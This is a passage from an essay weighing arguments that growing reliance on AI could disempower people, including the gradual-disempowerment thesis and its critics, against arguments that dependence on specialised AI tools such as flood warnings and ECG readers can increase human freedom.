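Governments need people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even in countries where they cannot vote. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded mainly by sources such as oil depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other states might become similar. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated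 weapons might not need their consent.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this hard to stop, even though people would presumably notice and object, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Citizens might keep the right to vote while their representatives relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

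*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people would face competition from teams of humans and AI before they faced it from AI alone. Such teams could win because they were more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well.

Most of this argument is about jobs that people can do themselves, so it goes well beyond capability dependence. People lose power both when they need AI more and when institutions need them less, and the two changes would be much more dangerous together. The residents of the plain depend on a company for their safety, but they can still bargain as long as the town needs them to pay taxes and staff the fire brigade.

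One set of critical notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies and the machines, and the income would go to them. The result would be a world run by a small number of owners and officials. The notes guess that a world in which no human has power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. (Their author calls them very rough and spent only a couple of days on them.)

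This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it does little to address concerns about freedom, because a person without power is no freer when a few hundred others have plenty of it.

The notes also argue that people are often selfish and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to an AI that reliably served them. The AI might well make better decisions, but if people could not take the power back, they would be in the position of the slave with the kind master. Someone can reasonably think that good results are worth this loss of freedom, as long as they admit that freedom is being lost.

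Another objection in the notes is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. This is more convincing for some kinds of dependence than for others. In the town's case, waiting makes the response more expensive because more people move to the plain every year.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory on sociological grounds. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which a loss of human influence could lead to further loss, but Jedlička finds nothing in their scenario that counteracts it, even though people in real societies organise, protest and fight. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. He also suggests that some of the most serious upheaval could come from people's reactions to the expectation of very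 powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself.

People have begun to push back, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. It is less clear whether they will do so in time. The town could most easily have refused the AI before anyone moved to the plain, but at that point the AI was saving two lives per flood and people had no reason to protest.

### How dependence can make people freer

There is a strong argument that people can depend on AI without becoming less free, just as people with type 1 diabetes depend completely on insulin. Their bodies cannot make it, and no amount of effort or practice would change that. Before doctors began using insulin in 1922, the diagnosis usually meant death within a few years. Insulin gives people decades in which to work, travel and raise children. This dependence clearly does not make them less free overall, although a seller who can set any price has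 power over them.

Few people in a modern city could find clean water or grow their own food, and most would be less free if they had to spend their days doing so. Much of what AI does for people is similar. A patient whose weak heart AI detects in time has more choices than one who dies of it, and 9,800 more people have homes on the plain because of the flood warnings.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that people can give up autonomy in one task and gain it overall. Programmers who rely on AI may become worse at writing code alone, but this may not matter if they can build more of what they want. Dependence is even less of a concern when people use AI for tasks they could not do themselves, because they had no autonomy in those tasks to give up.

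Buijsman and colleagues are more worried when people lose control over their decisions or their values. They stress that people must be able to tell when a tool is failing. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during an MRI scan knows that the image will be inaccurate and can pause the scan. AI systems seldom give such clear signs, so people may rely on one when it is working against what they want. When a system does something no human can, the town or hospital using it usually has to check for failures itself by comparing the AI's answers with what happened.

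People have long worried about this kind of dependence. Plato has Socrates warn that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues accept that writing, printing and calculators did not cause the collapse in human ability that people feared, but they think AI differs from these earlier tools in three ways. It can replace judgement, whereas a calculator replaces only arithmetic. Companies often design it to keep people using it, and many systems learn about their users.

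These are good reasons to be careful with a chatbot that someone consults about everything. They hardly apply to a network that reads ECGs, which does one job and does not depend on keeping a doctor's attention or learning the doctor's habits. The comparison with older tools therefore works well for specialised systems, which do much of the work that people could never do themselves.

Green accepts that people need fire and electricity, but considers dependence on a machine's intelligence "another thing entirely". He compares people who rely on it to children whose parents make all their choices. The comparison fits someone who lets an AI decide how they should live, but not a council that receives a flood warning, knows how often such warnings have been wrong, and decides for itself whether to evacuate 10,000 people.
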